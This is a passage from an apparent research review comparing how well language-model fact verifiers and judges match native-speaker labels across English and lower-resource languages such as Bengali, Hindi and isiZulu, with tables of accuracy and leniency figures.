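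The annotators also agreed with each other least in Azerbaijani, so the lower Claimify score may partly reflect less consistent human lists. GPT-5.1 scored about seven points below human agreement in Azerbaijani and eight below in English. This comparison is approximate because Song and colleagues calculated the model scores and human agreement slightly differently.

The absolute scores are probably too favourable to GPT-5.1 and Claimify, because the annotators revised drafts that GPT-5.1 had made with a version of Claimify. Song and colleagues also preferred sentences whose draft claims closely matched the text, which may have left out sentences the model found difficult. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, decided which claims matched. The results suggest that GPT-5.1 can read Azerbaijani well enough to extract claims from it, but they don't show how well it would write those claims in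 Azerbaijani.

The number of claims extracted may also vary from model to model. In *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak*, Makaiová, Fajčík and Jarolím (2025) asked models to extract the claims worth fact-checking from comments under news articles. In 60 Czech comments, a human found an average of 2.17 such claims per comment. On average, GPT-4.1 extracted 1.65 more per comment than the human, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1.23 more, and GPT-4o mini 0.43 more. When the prompt included the expected number of claims, GPT-4.1's similarity to the human list, as rated by another model, rose from 43 to 65 out of 100.

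People also disagreed about the number of claims. In a separate set of 120 Czech and Slovak comments, with about three claims each, two annotators' counts differed by an average of 2.07, though one annotator had misunderstood parts of the task. The task also involved deciding what is worth checking, a source of disagreement that FActScore avoids. Makaiová and colleagues describe Czech and Slovak as underrepresented in fact-checking research, which doesn't mean that the languages have little digital text. They didn't test English comments, so their results can't show whether models misjudge the number of claims more often outside English.

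*Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (Devasier, Putta and colleagues, 2026) provides weaker evidence, about writing claims rather than extracting them from text. Qwen3, a large open model, turned figures from English-language OECD tables into claims in four languages. Two language models checked the claims for factual accuracy, and one native speaker per language then rated a sample of those that passed as good or bad. The raters judged 87% of the claims good in English, 91% in Chinese and 88% in Spanish, but only 66% in Hindi.

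According to the Hindi annotator's comments, another 13% of the claims had only a minor problem with the phrase "among OECD countries", which Devasier and colleagues later judged acceptable. Counting those claims as good raises the Hindi figure to 79%. The remaining eight-point gap with English could be due to chance, because the sample had only 49 Hindi claims.

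## How often do verifiers agree with human labels, and does agreement fall as resources fall?

Vu and colleagues compared four verifiers with the native labels in Spanish, Arabic and Bengali, and three of them became less accurate as resources fell. The verifiers were January 2024 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, and Mistral 7B, a small open model. All four judged the same claims, from biographies by GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. Accuracy fell steeply for GPT-3.5 and Mistral and more gently for GPT-4. Gemini Pro's accuracy didn't clearly depend on the language, although Vu and colleagues write in their introduction that accuracy fell for every verifier.

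Each test ran once, at a temperature of 0.7, which makes a model's answers partly random. Small differences between languages could change if someone repeated the tests.

### How the choice of human labels changes the result

Vu and colleagues plotted these accuracies without printing the numbers. The closest exact figures are in their appendix and appear to come from the smaller set of 32 biographies per language. These figures cover Gemini Pro's agreement with annotators who used only the person's page in that language's Wikipedia, and each of the four verifiers' agreement with annotators who could search the whole internet. In both cases, the verifiers saw only passages from the Wikipedia page.

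| Language | Writer | Gemini Pro, one-page labels | Gemini Pro, internet labels | GPT-4, internet labels | GPT-3.5, internet labels | Mistral 7B, internet labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Gemini Pro | 72.7 | 74.3 | 86.2 | 81.3 | 77.9 |
| Spanish | GPT-4 | 73.9 | 74.0 | 91.0 | 89.8 | 84.0 |
| Arabic | Gemini Pro | 80.8 | 77.9 | 85.9 | 79.5 | 73.4 |
| Arabic | GPT-4 | 78.8 | 78.3 | 93.3 | 88.9 | 80.6 |
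| Bengali | Gemini Pro | 71.9 | 60.6 | 86.0 | 65.2 | 55.6 |
| Bengali | GPT-4 | 70.6 | 55.1 | 90.9 | 70.0 | 59.0 |

With internet labels, GPT-4 was about as accurate in Bengali as in Spanish, while Gemini Pro was 14 to 19 points less accurate in Bengali. In the main test, which used Wikipedia-based labels, GPT-4's accuracy declined and Gemini Pro's held steady. So which model's accuracy falls depends on which human labels we treat as correct.

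Accepting a true claim that the page omits, such as the one about Sarkar's botany teaching, counts as an error under the one-page labels but not under the internet labels. Bengali pages lack more of the relevant information, so the two sets of labels differ most in Bengali. The one-page labels are the fairer test of how well a verifier checks claims against its source, but exact figures for them are available only for Gemini Pro.

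Even those figures aren't fully comparable across languages. Gemini Pro's Spanish scores match a run with five retrieved passages, while its Arabic and Bengali scores match runs with eight. When Vu and colleagues measured accuracy against the internet labels, Gemini Pro scored about four points higher in Spanish with eight passages than with five. Eight passages would probably raise its Spanish accuracy on the one-page labels too, and the scores might then show some decline from Spanish to Bengali.

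Plain accuracy also depends on the share of claims that are supported. In the full set, annotators found that the person's page supported about 83% of the claims in GPT-4's Spanish biographies, compared with 72% in Bengali. A program that accepted every claim would therefore be about 11 points less accurate in Bengali than in Spanish. GPT-4 tends to accept too many claims and Gemini Pro too few, so a drop in the share of supported claims lowers GPT-4's accuracy and raises Gemini Pro's. This could explain part of the contrast between them in the main test.

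The same comparison makes some of the accuracies in the table look much worse. On the smaller set, under the one-page labels, accepting every claim in GPT-4's Spanish biographies would be right about 88% of the time, while Gemini Pro was right 73.9% of the time. In Bengali, accepting every claim would be right about 60% of the time, and Gemini Pro was right 70.6% of the time. By this standard, Gemini Pro's verdicts were more useful in Bengali than in Spanish, though slightly less accurate. Balanced accuracy would correct for the mix of claims, but Vu and colleagues don't report it.

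### Balanced accuracy in five languages

Alfano, Al Marjani and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators*, report balanced accuracy using the native labels in MEMERAG. They mainly wanted to train better judges but also tested models without that training as a baseline. They gave each model a document and one sentence at a time, along with definitions of several kinds of faithfulness error. The model had to decide whether the sentence was faithful to the document, name any error and explain its verdict.

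The table gives results for four judges released in 2024. Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 are general-purpose open models. MiniCheck-7B is a specialised judge trained only on English data. A judge that always gave the same answer would score 50.

| Judge | English | Spanish | French | German | Hindi | English minus Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6 | 61.6 | 63.5 | 57.9 | 57.5 | 12.1 |
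| Gemma 2 9B | 76.3 | 73.8 | 72.1 | 67.9 | 69.1 | 7.2 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 79.1 | 73.2 | 66.1 | 71.5 | 73.0 | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.6 | 81.0 | 75.6 | 76.1 | 76.7 | 2.9 |

All four judges did worse in Hindi than in English, and the gap was smallest for the largest model. But MEMERAG has only about 350 Hindi sentences, roughly 90 of them unsupported, so chance alone could produce a gap of six or seven points between two languages. Only Qwen2.5-7B's gap is clearly larger than that. Gemma's is borderline, and the gaps for MiniCheck and Qwen2.5-72B could be due to chance.

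Hindi isn't consistently the hardest language. Gemma scored lower in German than in Hindi, and MiniCheck and Qwen2.5-72B scored lower in both French and German than in Hindi. French and German have far more digital text than Hindi, so resources alone can't explain these results. MiniCheck was trained only on English and might be expected to do worst in a language with a different script, but its lowest score was in French, 13 points below English.

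A likely reason for the uneven pattern is that MEMERAG's questions and answers differ between languages. The Hindi answers are short, which may make them easier to check. The table understates how much worse the judges are at reading Hindi if the Hindi items are easier, and overstates it if they are harder or their labels are noisier. The scores alone don't show which is the case.

Alfano and colleagues also used FRANK, a collection of English news summaries with human labels for each sentence. They tested the judges on the original and on a machine translation into Italian, so this comparison uses the same items in both languages.

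| Judge | English original | Italian translation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.0 | 68.4 | 6.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.5 | 81.5 | 4.0 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 84.6 | 81.6 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.5 | 85.6 | 1.9 |

Every judge lost some accuracy, and the largest model again lost the least. Translation errors may account for part of each loss. Alfano and colleagues also translated FRANK into other languages, but they left out Hindi after inspecting the translations and finding them poor.

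None of these languages, including Hindi, is low-resource under Joshi's classification. Alfano and colleagues used mFACE only for Arabic, where the four judges scored between 64.2 and 76.7. Running the same judges on mFACE's labels for ten African languages would extend the comparison inexpensively.

### Newer judges in well-resourced languages

*MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025) provides a comparison for how closely stronger judges match people in high-resource languages. It used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to label short factual answers in English, French, Spanish and German. A rule-based program split each answer at punctuation marks and common function words, often producing fragments, such as a name or a number, rather than the self-contained statements that FActScore uses. Each model then read passages from a relevant Wikipedia page and marked every piece correct or incorrect.

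Two people fluent in all four languages labelled 200 of the answers, 50 per language, under the same instructions. The models' labels agreed with one person's at a kappa of 0.82 and with the other's at 0.85, slightly below the 0.92 between the two people.

These values make the models look better than they are, because Dentan and colleagues first removed every answer on which GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 disagreed about at least one piece. This removed 24% of the answers and 39% of the pieces. Before the removal, the two models agreed with each other at 0.75, and the two people agreed at 0.80 on a sample of 100 answers. The removed answers were longer and more ambiguous, and a verifier in ordinary use would have to judge them too.

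Dentan and colleagues average human agreement across all four languages, which could hide a weaker result in one of them. They also asked whether the pieces were correct, not strictly whether the supplied passages supported them. Some of the remaining disagreements arose because the page lacked the necessary information. Their results give a rough upper reference point for judges from late 2024 and early 2025 on selected European-language text. Measuring any decline from that point would require a Bengali or isiZulu result from the same models.

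### The same statements in several languages

Two benchmarks from 2026 come closer to holding difficulty constant, because they contain matching items in each language. In both, a language model inserted errors into correct text, and native speakers checked the results. Using the inserted errors as labels avoids having to judge free-form text, but errors that a model inserts on request may be more obvious than those it makes by accident.

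In *Halluverse-M3*, Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026) cover English, Arabic, Turkish and Hindi. They translated English answers and dialogue summaries with Google Translate, and native speakers removed the bad translations. A model then changed each text by replacing a name or other entity, altering a relation such as the order of two events, or adding an unsupported statement. The judge saw the original and altered versions together and had to identify which of the three types of change had been made, so random guessing would be right about a third of the time.

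The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the 14 models tested.

| Model | Text | English | Arabic | Turkish | Hindi | English minus Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Answers | 87.1 | 83.6 | 83.0 | 79.7 | 7.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | Summaries | 78.6 | 74.3 | 73.2 | 69.8 | 8.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Answers | 85.2 | 81.4 | 80.7 | 77.2 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Summaries | 76.1 | 71.8 | 70.6 | 67.1 | 9.0 |
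| Qwen2.5-72B | Answers | 78.8 | 75.1 | 74.4 | 71.0 | 7.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Summaries | 69.7 | 65.3 | 63.9 | 60.3 | 9.4 |
| Mistral 7B | Answers | 65.5 | 61.5 | 60.3 | 56.7 | 8.8 |
| Mistral 7B | Summaries | 56.1 | 51.4 | 50.2 | 46.8 | 9.3 |

All 14 models did best in English and worst in Hindi. GPT-4o had the highest score in every column, with 88.6% on English answers and 81.2% on Hindi ones. But it had also inserted the errors, which Abdaljalil and colleagues acknowledge may have given it an advantage.

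For every model, from a small 2023 model to GPT-4.1, results are 7.0 to 8.8 points lower in Hindi than in English on answers and 8.2 to 9.4 points lower on summaries. This gap varies little between models of very different ability, whereas on MEMERAG the gap for Qwen2.5-72B was less than a quarter of the gap for Qwen2.5-7B. The Hindi items themselves may therefore be part of the cause. Editing introduced grammatical errors into many Hindi texts, and although the annotators excluded these, some awkward texts may have remained. The annotators also agreed less in Hindi (a kappa of 0.74) than in English (0.83). Alternatively, all the models may share a similar weakness in Hindi.

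GPT-4o's accuracy on answers was lower in Hindi for every error type, by 6.5 points for entities, 7.7 for relations and 7.0 for added statements, so the mix of errors doesn't explain the gap. However, the task was to name the type of a known error. A verifier has to decide whether a claim contains an error in the first place, without a corrected version to compare it with.

Ralethe and Buys (2026), in *Multi-Hall-SA*, tested languages with far fewer resources: isiZulu, isiXhosa, Sepedi and Sesotho. They used pages about public services from a South African government website, which publishes them in English and in these languages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet extracted statements found in both versions of a page and then made the same change in each. For example, it changed the deadline for claiming unemployment insurance from six months after losing a job to two years, in both English and isiZulu.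 Other changes affected organisations, places and amounts.

Ralethe and Buys tested four open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, including Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 3,500 statements per language, half of them altered. The models detected up to 23.6% fewer altered statements in the South African languages than in English. If that is a relative drop, a model that caught 80 of 100 altered statements in English would catch about 61 in the worst case.

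The detection gap also reflects only how well verifiers catch false statements. A model that called every statement false would detect every error but reject every true statement, so the gap can't be treated as a gap in balanced accuracy.

Flaws in the data probably explain only a small part of the gap. Two annotators per language checked 500 pairs of statements, and both accepted 90% of them. Both found errors or mismatches in 6% of the isiZulu pairs and almost 10% of the Sepedi pairs. If a change appears in the English statement but not in its counterpart, a model that correctly accepts the counterpart is marked wrong. But among the altered statements whose classification the annotators agreed on, 96% had the same change in both languages.

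The models' lack of background knowledge seems to matter more. When Ralethe and Buys supplied relevant knowledge, the gap between English and the other languages shrank by 59% on average. They describe this as the most a real search component could achieve, since it would sometimes return the wrong text. FActScore always gives the verifier passages from a source, so the smaller gap is more relevant to claim verification. Ralethe and Buys also note that larger commercial models might do better than the four they tested.

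### Script, training data and output format

Tests on more languages suggest that narrower causes explain some of the differences better than the broad label "low-resource" does. The widest comparison, *Cross-Lingual Fact Verification* by Shcharbakova, Anikina and colleagues, uses X-Fact, a collection of claims from fact-checking websites in 25 non-English languages. It tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral Nemo 12B, both with a few worked examples and after training on X-Fact data. Each model received a claim with evidence and had to choose one of seven verdicts, such as "true", "mostly false" or "complicated".

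Scores were low in every language. Shcharbakova and colleagues report macro-F1, which gives each of the seven categories a score that reflects both missed and mistaken verdicts, then averages those scores. Random guessing would reach about 0.14 at most. The trained version of Qwen2.5 had the best results, with 0.34 in Norwegian and about 0.31 in Polish and Indonesian. German scores ranged from about 0.12 to 0.25 depending on the model and setting. Scores in Arabic, Georgian, Bengali, Gujarati, Punjabi and Marathi stayed below 0.13 with every model, which is no better than guessing.

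These results don't follow resource level. Shcharbakova and colleagues merged Joshi's classes into three groups, with Norwegian and Indonesian in the lowest and Arabic in the highest. They found a more consistent difference by script, with languages in the Latin alphabet generally scoring higher. But the claims, websites and mix of verdicts also differ by language. Indonesian may have had easier claims, for example, so the results don't establish either script or resources as a cause.

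One cause is easier to see in the output. The instructions asked for a verdict in English, but the trained models often answered in another language or not at all. Mistral Nemo failed this way on 20% of the claims in the main test, including 174 in Arabic and 159 in Tamil that it answered in the language of the claim. Llama 3.1 failed on about 6%, almost all of them in Georgian and Tamil. Qwen2.5 failed on two of the 3,826 claims.

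A model may give the right verdict in Tamil, but a program that looks for an English word will treat it as invalid. Some of the low accuracy in these languages therefore comes from failing to follow instructions rather than misunderstanding the claim. An output format is easier to correct than a misreading, but researchers can tell the two problems apart only if they report invalid answers separately, as Shcharbakova and colleagues do.

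Gaps in training data can also cause problems in languages with plenty of text. Vu and colleagues tested BLOOMZ, an older open model, on the translated claims and compared its verdicts in each language with its verdicts in English. The Russian and Vietnamese verdicts matched the English ones less well than the team expected for languages with so much text. The team attributes this to the data used to tune BLOOMZ to follow instructions, which contained no Russian and less Vietnamese than Arabic.

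Dentan and colleagues saw something similar in Spanish. They used their labels to test five methods that predict a model's errors from the probabilities it assigned to its own words. Two of the methods also used a small model, optimised for English, that checks whether one text follows from another. Both did poorly outside English, especially in Spanish, which is one of the best-resourced languages in the world. The amount of a language in a judge's training data may predict how well the judge does in that language better than the amount of text that exists in it.

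### Agreement with people and consistency between languages

Some research on multilingual judges measures whether a model gives the same verdict on the same item in different languages. If the verdicts differ, some must be wrong, because equivalent sources can't both support a claim and fail to support it. High consistency doesn't show that the verdicts are correct, though, since a verifier that accepts every claim would also be perfectly consistent.

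Vu and colleagues used their translated claims to measure consistency. Gemini Pro's verdicts on two language versions of the same claim had an average agreement of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for GPT-3.5 and 0.83 for Mistral. Mistral's agreement with its own English verdicts fell as resources fell. In a second test, they translated the native claims and Wikipedia pages into English and checked whether the verdicts changed. GPT-4 and Gemini Pro usually gave the same verdict both times. GPT-3.5 and Mistral changed theirs much more often in the lower-resource languages, where their accuracy also fell most.

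Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, report a Fleiss' kappa of only about 0.3 across 25 languages. This figure isn't directly comparable with those of Vu and colleagues, which appear to be simple percentages of matching verdicts. Kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance, so 85% agreement can correspond to a kappa of about 0.64 if 70% of the verdicts are "supported". The two studies also used different tasks and models. A kappa of 0.3 is still low, and it is a good reason not to assume that a judge validated in English will behave the same way in other languages. It doesn't measure how often the judges were right in any language.

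Kang, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2024), in *Comparing Hallucination Detection Methods for Multilingual Generation*, conclude that automatic methods fail for lower-resource languages, but they tested methods that predate the use of large language models as judges. These included counting shared words and using a small model to decide whether a Wikipedia sentence implies a generated one. The test texts were biographies in 19 languages, generated by BLOOMZ-mt, a version of BLOOMZ.

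The study had human labels only in English and Chinese, from one annotator per language. In those two languages, the best method's scores correlated at 0.49 with the share of facts in a sentence that the annotator judged supported. For sentences with a single fact, which are closest to a FActScore claim, the correlation was 0.35.

For the other languages, Kang and colleagues' evidence is a comparison of two automatic scores, one that checks a biography against Wikipedia and one that checks it against other biographies of the same person by the same model. The scores correlated at 0.55 in English and 0.56 in Chinese, but only 0.16 in Russian and 0.05 in Korean. Kang and colleagues count Russian and Korean as low-resource, although Joshi and colleagues put both in class 4. BLOOMZ-mt averaged only two tokens per biography in Korean and about ten in Russian, so the methods had very little to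 compare. The low correlations may show that the model couldn't write in these languages, and they don't establish whether the methods would have matched a native speaker's labels.

Studies that compare language-model judges with people in lower-resource languages often concern tasks other than verifying claims. *PARIKSHA* (Watts et al., 2024) studied ratings of chatbot answers in ten Indian languages. People and models agreed fairly well when choosing the better of two answers, but less well when rating answers one at a time, especially in Bengali and Odia. Labelling a claim is more like rating a single answer, because neither involves choosing between two texts. But ratings of answers also depend on style and usefulness, and people may disagree about those more than about whether a page supports a claim.

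A study from August 2026 found a more favourable result for a newer judge. People confirmed 104 of its 117 verdicts, or 89%, in seven languages that included Igbo and Yoruba. But the judge was classifying how other models had failed, not deciding whether a source supported a claim. The sample also averages only about 17 verdicts per language, so the judge could be noticeably worse in Igbo or Yoruba than in the other languages without this being visible in the total.

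## Do verifiers lean towards "supported" or towards "unsupported"?

The direction depends on the verifier. In the main test by Vu and colleagues, GPT-4 gave FActScores well above the human ones in Spanish, Arabic and Bengali, while Gemini Pro 1.0 gave lower scores than humans in all three. GPT-3.5's scores were too high in Spanish and Arabic but close to the human score in Bengali. Mistral 7B's were close in Spanish and Arabic but much too low in Bengali.

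Vu and colleagues show these scores only in a plot, but they give exact scores for the smaller set of 32 biographies per language. The table subtracts the human score from each verifier's score, so a positive number means the verifier was too lenient. It uses the human scores based on the person's Wikipedia page alone.

| Language | Writer | Human score | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro | Mistral 7B |
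|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Gemini Pro | 75.4 | +2.8 | +6.3 | −12.1 | −3.3 |
| Spanish | GPT-4 | 88.4 | +3.3 | +2.5 | −15.6 | −4.0 |
| Arabic | Gemini Pro | 61.6 | +6.8 | +7.6 | −5.2 | −4.1 |
| Arabic | GPT-4 | 81.5 | +12.0 | +7.4 | −7.8 | −3.0 |
| Bengali | Gemini Pro | 57.5 | +16.5 | +1.6 | −13.7 | −12.5 |
| Bengali | GPT-4 | 60.2 | +31.5 | +10.9 | −7.2 | −0.7 |

GPT-4 was too lenient and Gemini Pro too harsh in every row, as in the main test. The results for GPT-3.5 and Mistral match the main test less well. In Bengali, GPT-3.5 was clearly too lenient on GPT-4's biographies, and Mistral was harsh only on Gemini's. A few people with very short Wikipedia pages could cause such differences in a set this small, so the main test is better evidence for these two verifiers.

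The score GPT-4 gave in Bengali was 31.5 points too high, so it must have wrongly accepted at least 31.5 of every 100 claims. Annotators found about 40 of every 100 claims unsupported by the page, so GPT-4 must have accepted at least 79% of the claims it should have rejected. The same calculation for its Spanish biographies gives a minimum of 28%.

### Close scores with inaccurate verdicts

In the main test, GPT-3.5's verdicts on individual claims were least accurate in Bengali, but its score was also closest to the human score in that language, because it wrongly accepted about as many claims as it wrongly rejected.

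On the smaller set, for example, Gemini Pro's scores for GPT-4's biographies were about equally far off in Arabic (7.8 points too low) and Bengali (7.2 points too low), but it misjudged 21% of the claims in Arabic and 29% in Bengali. These figures imply about 6.7 false acceptances and 14.5 false rejections per 100 claims in Arabic, compared with 11.1 and 18.3 in Bengali. Bengali had about four more errors of each kind per 100 claims, and these extra errors nearly cancelled out in the score.

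### Memory and retrieved text

To find out why verifiers and native speakers disagreed, Vu and colleagues examined 60 disagreements per language for each of two verifiers, GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, with half drawn from each writer's biographies. They sampled false acceptances and false rejections in proportion to how often each occurred. For each claim, they read the biography subject's whole Wikipedia page and, if it didn't mention the claim, looked for support elsewhere.

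| Cause of the disagreement | GPT-4, Spanish | GPT-4, Arabic | GPT-4, Bengali | Gemini Pro, Spanish | Gemini Pro, Arabic | Gemini Pro, Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepted a true claim missing from the page | 29 | 31 | 40 | 12 | 11 | 12 |
| Verifier accepted a claim with no support anywhere | 10 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Verifier misread a retrieved passage | 2 | 5 | 2 | 9 | 13 | 11 |
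| Search component missed the relevant passage | 2 | 4 | 3 | 18 | 7 | 8 |
| Evidence was in a table that the verifier never received | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| Claim was debatable | 6 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Other | 9 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 11 | 6 |

The first two rows contain only false acceptances, in which the verifier labeled a claim "supported" although the page had no information on the subject. They account for 123 of GPT-4's 180 disagreements but only 41 of Gemini Pro's. For example, GPT-4 accepted the Spanish claim that Trygve Lie, the first Secretary-General of the United Nations, tried to promote peace. The Spanish page doesn't mention this, but the English one describes his peacekeeping work. GPT-4 also accepted that films by the Indonesian actor Surya Saputra had received good reviews internationally, but Vu and colleagues found no solid evidence for this.

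Missed passages and missing tables caused 65 of Gemini Pro's disagreements and 17 of GPT-4's. Gemini Pro rejected the Arabic claim that the footballer Neymar's transfer was worth 222 million euros. The Arabic page gives that figure, but the search component didn't return the passage. Gemini Pro also rejected the claim that the tennis player Margaret Court won her first major tournament at the Australian championships. That win appears only in a table, and the program that converted the page to plain text left it out.

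In both cases, Gemini Pro never received the evidence, so it didn't misread anything. GPT-4 presumably had similar gaps in its evidence, but it could have accepted a claim about such a famous transfer from memory. Its verdict would then match the annotator's, so the retrieval failure wouldn't appear among its errors.

Relying on retrieved text and relying on memory push the score in opposite directions. If a verifier strictly follows the retrieved text, missing a passage can remove support for a claim but can't add any, so retrieval failures make the verifier harsher. A model's memory often contains true facts that the page omits, so a verifier that uses it has more grounds to accept claims. In the invented Sarkar biography, a missed passage cut the score from 57% to 29%, while a verifier with her teaching career in memory would give a score of 86%.

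Vu and colleagues also had the verifiers judge the smaller set without Wikipedia text. Gemini Pro accepted 53.0% of the claims in GPT-4's Bengali biographies when it had passages from the page and 86.2% when it didn't. The share it accepted was higher without the passages in all six combinations of language and writer, by 12 to 34 points. Its high rejection rate therefore came mostly from what it did or didn't find in the passages, not from a general tendency to reject claims.

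GPT-4's score also rose by 2 to 19 points without the page, so it was using the page to some extent, even though it often accepted claims that the page didn't support. Without the page, the share of claims Mistral accepted fell by 13 to 14 points in Spanish and Arabic but rose by 13 to 16 points in Bengali. Whether relying on memory makes a verifier lenient depends on what information the model has memorized and how it treats claims it can't check.

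In 40 of its 60 disagreements in Bengali, GPT-4 accepted a true claim that was missing from the page, compared with 29 in Spanish and 31 in Arabic. Vu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 relies more on its memory when a language has fewer resources. However, the number of disagreements in which it accepted any claim missing from the page, true or not, rose only slightly, from 39 in Spanish and 40 in Arabic to 44 in Bengali, so the main change is that more of the accepted claims were true.

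A simpler explanation is that shorter pages omit more true facts, which would produce this pattern even if GPT-4 behaved the same way in every language. The difference between 29 and 40 is also only slightly larger than chance would easily produce. Each sample contains 60 disagreements no matter how many the verifier made, so the counts show the mix of errors but not how common they were.

Some false acceptances come from remarks that chatbots sometimes add about their own answers, such as a warning that the information may have changed. The extractor turns these remarks into claims, which the verifiers often accept but the annotators mark unsupported. These errors have little to do with memory or retrieval.

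### Whether accepting a true claim is an error

FActScore measures whether the source supports a claim, so all 123 of those acceptances by GPT-4 are errors, even though 100 of the claims were true. Judging claims by truth instead of source support can reverse the direction of a verifier's error. On the smaller set, GPT-4 was too lenient in all six combinations when annotators used only the Wikipedia page. When they searched the whole internet, its scores were 2 to 8 points too low in five of the six and 1.3 points too high in the other.

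The contrast is greatest for the Bengali biographies that GPT-4 wrote itself. GPT-4 accepted 91.7% of their claims when it acted as the verifier. Annotators found support for 60.2% of the claims on the person's page and for 97.5% on the internet. GPT-4's acceptance rate was therefore 31.5 points too high when measured against the person's page and 5.8 points too low when measured against the internet.

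GPT-4's reliance on memory brought its score for the Bengali biographies closer to the share of claims that were true. But nearly all the claims were true, so a verifier that accepted everything would have come even closer. Gemini Pro's Arabic biographies were a harder test, because annotators could confirm only 70.4% of their claims on the internet. GPT-4 needed the Wikipedia page to catch false claims in these biographies. Using memory alone, it accepted 87.3% of the claims, about 17 points too many. With the page, its score was only 2 points too low, and its accuracy rose from 75.3% to 85.9%.

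Verdicts from memory are also hard to audit, because the reader has no passage to check. And if researchers want to know whether a chatbot kept to the documents it received, it doesn't matter whether a claim it added is true. GPT-4 tends to accept such claims, which would hide the additions the researchers are trying to measure.

By the page-based labels, GPT-4's leniency in Bengali was nearly twice as large on its own biographies as on Gemini Pro's. Researchers have found that language models sometimes prefer their own output, but this difference does not necessarily show favouritism. The internet supported more claims than the page did, by 37 points for GPT-4's biographies and 24 for Gemini's, so a verifier that accepts true claims from memory would look more lenient on GPT-4's biographies even if it had no preference between the writers. By the internet labels, GPT-4 was slightly too harsh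 on both sets, by 5.8 points on its own and 7.8 on Gemini's.

### High scores from quality judges

Earlier research found that GPT-4 was too generous when rating the quality of text. *Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?* (Hada, Gumma and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's ratings with more than 20,000 human judgements, with three people rating each of 7,373 texts in English and eight other languages. The texts came from a writing application, also running on GPT-4, that wrote documents from a short prompt, continued passages and summarised text.

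The ratings covered how natural the language sounded, the quality of the content and how well the output did its task, each from 0 to 2, plus yes-or-no ratings for harmful content and hallucinations. On the three quality scales, GPT-4 gave the top mark in most cases, even when the human raters disagreed or gave lower marks. In Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese, the raters disagreed on 26% of the ratings, and GPT-4 almost never gave a 0 or a 1 in those cases. Hada and colleagues describe this bias towards high marks as most evident in languages with non-Latin scripts, such as Chinese and Japanese, and in lower-resource ones, such as Czech.

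All of these languages, including Czech, are in class 4 or 5 of Joshi's classification, so none is low-resource. The human ratings were also mostly positive, so Hada and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether GPT-4 agreed with people because it judged well or because it tended to give high marks. More detailed instructions reduced the bias slightly.

The finding may not carry over to claim verification. People can reasonably disagree about whether a text sounds natural, and GPT-4's tendency to give high marks was clearest where they disagreed. Whether a page supports a date of birth is usually a matter of fact. Of the five ratings, the one for hallucination is closest to a verifier's verdict, but the result about high marks doesn't include it. Judging quality also doesn't involve the retrieval failures that made Gemini Pro lean towards "unsupported".

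*METAL* (Hada, Gumma and colleagues, 2024), by the same group, introduced a second dataset aimed at a better balance of good and bad texts. GPT-4 wrote both good and deliberately bad summaries of news articles in ten languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Bengali and Swahili. The group kept one summary per article, 100 per language, and three native speakers rated each. When all three agreed, the marks from GPT-4 and PaLM 2, a Google model, were distributed much like the human ones. When only two agreed, both models gave the top mark too often. The models' overly high marks therefore weren't just a product of the first dataset's mostly positive ratings, although this result again pools the three quality scales and all the languages.

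For hallucinations in the second dataset, GPT-4's F1 against the human verdicts, with brief instructions, was 0.85 in English, 0.90 in Swahili and 0.74 in Bengali. Agreement between the annotators was 0.85, 0.93 and 0.97, respectively. GPT-4 matched the human verdicts less well in Bengali than in Swahili, even though Swahili has fewer resources by Joshi's classification. But F1 doesn't show the direction of the errors, so GPT-4 may have missed hallucinations in Bengali or reported ones that native speakers didn't see.

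In claim verification, Gemini Pro and Mistral both gave Bengali biographies scores that were too low. Doğruöz and colleagues warn in their survey that language-model judges often overestimate performance in low-resource languages. That concern is reasonable for quality ratings, but it would be a poor general rule for claim verification.

### Judges from 2025 and 2026

A search found no false-rejection or false-acceptance rates by language for judges released in 2025 or 2026. The closest evidence on current models is in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026). In that study, nine models turned short lists of facts into sentences in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a Slavic language with about 25,000 speakers in Germany. Some facts were real, some involved invented people and places, and some were false because a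 program had swapped in the wrong name or date. Judges then rated from 1 to 5 how faithfully each text conveyed its list, whether or not the list was true.

The researchers rated 648 of the texts themselves. Kimi K3, their main judge model, was more lenient, rating real facts 0.35 points higher than they did, invented ones 0.25 higher and false ones 0.16 higher. Reliance on memory could explain this, since a judge that recognises a fact may check it less carefully against the list.

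Kimi's leniency probably has some cause other than recognising true statements. In another of the paper's tests, Kimi labelled each text as factual, fictional or false. It gave the texts it called factual an average faithfulness rating of 4.38, close to the human average of 4.33. It gave the texts it called false an average of 4.05, while humans gave them 3.77, so it was more lenient when it labelled a text false. It also mislabelled as false 44% of the real facts, which concerned local Czech and Slovak subjects.

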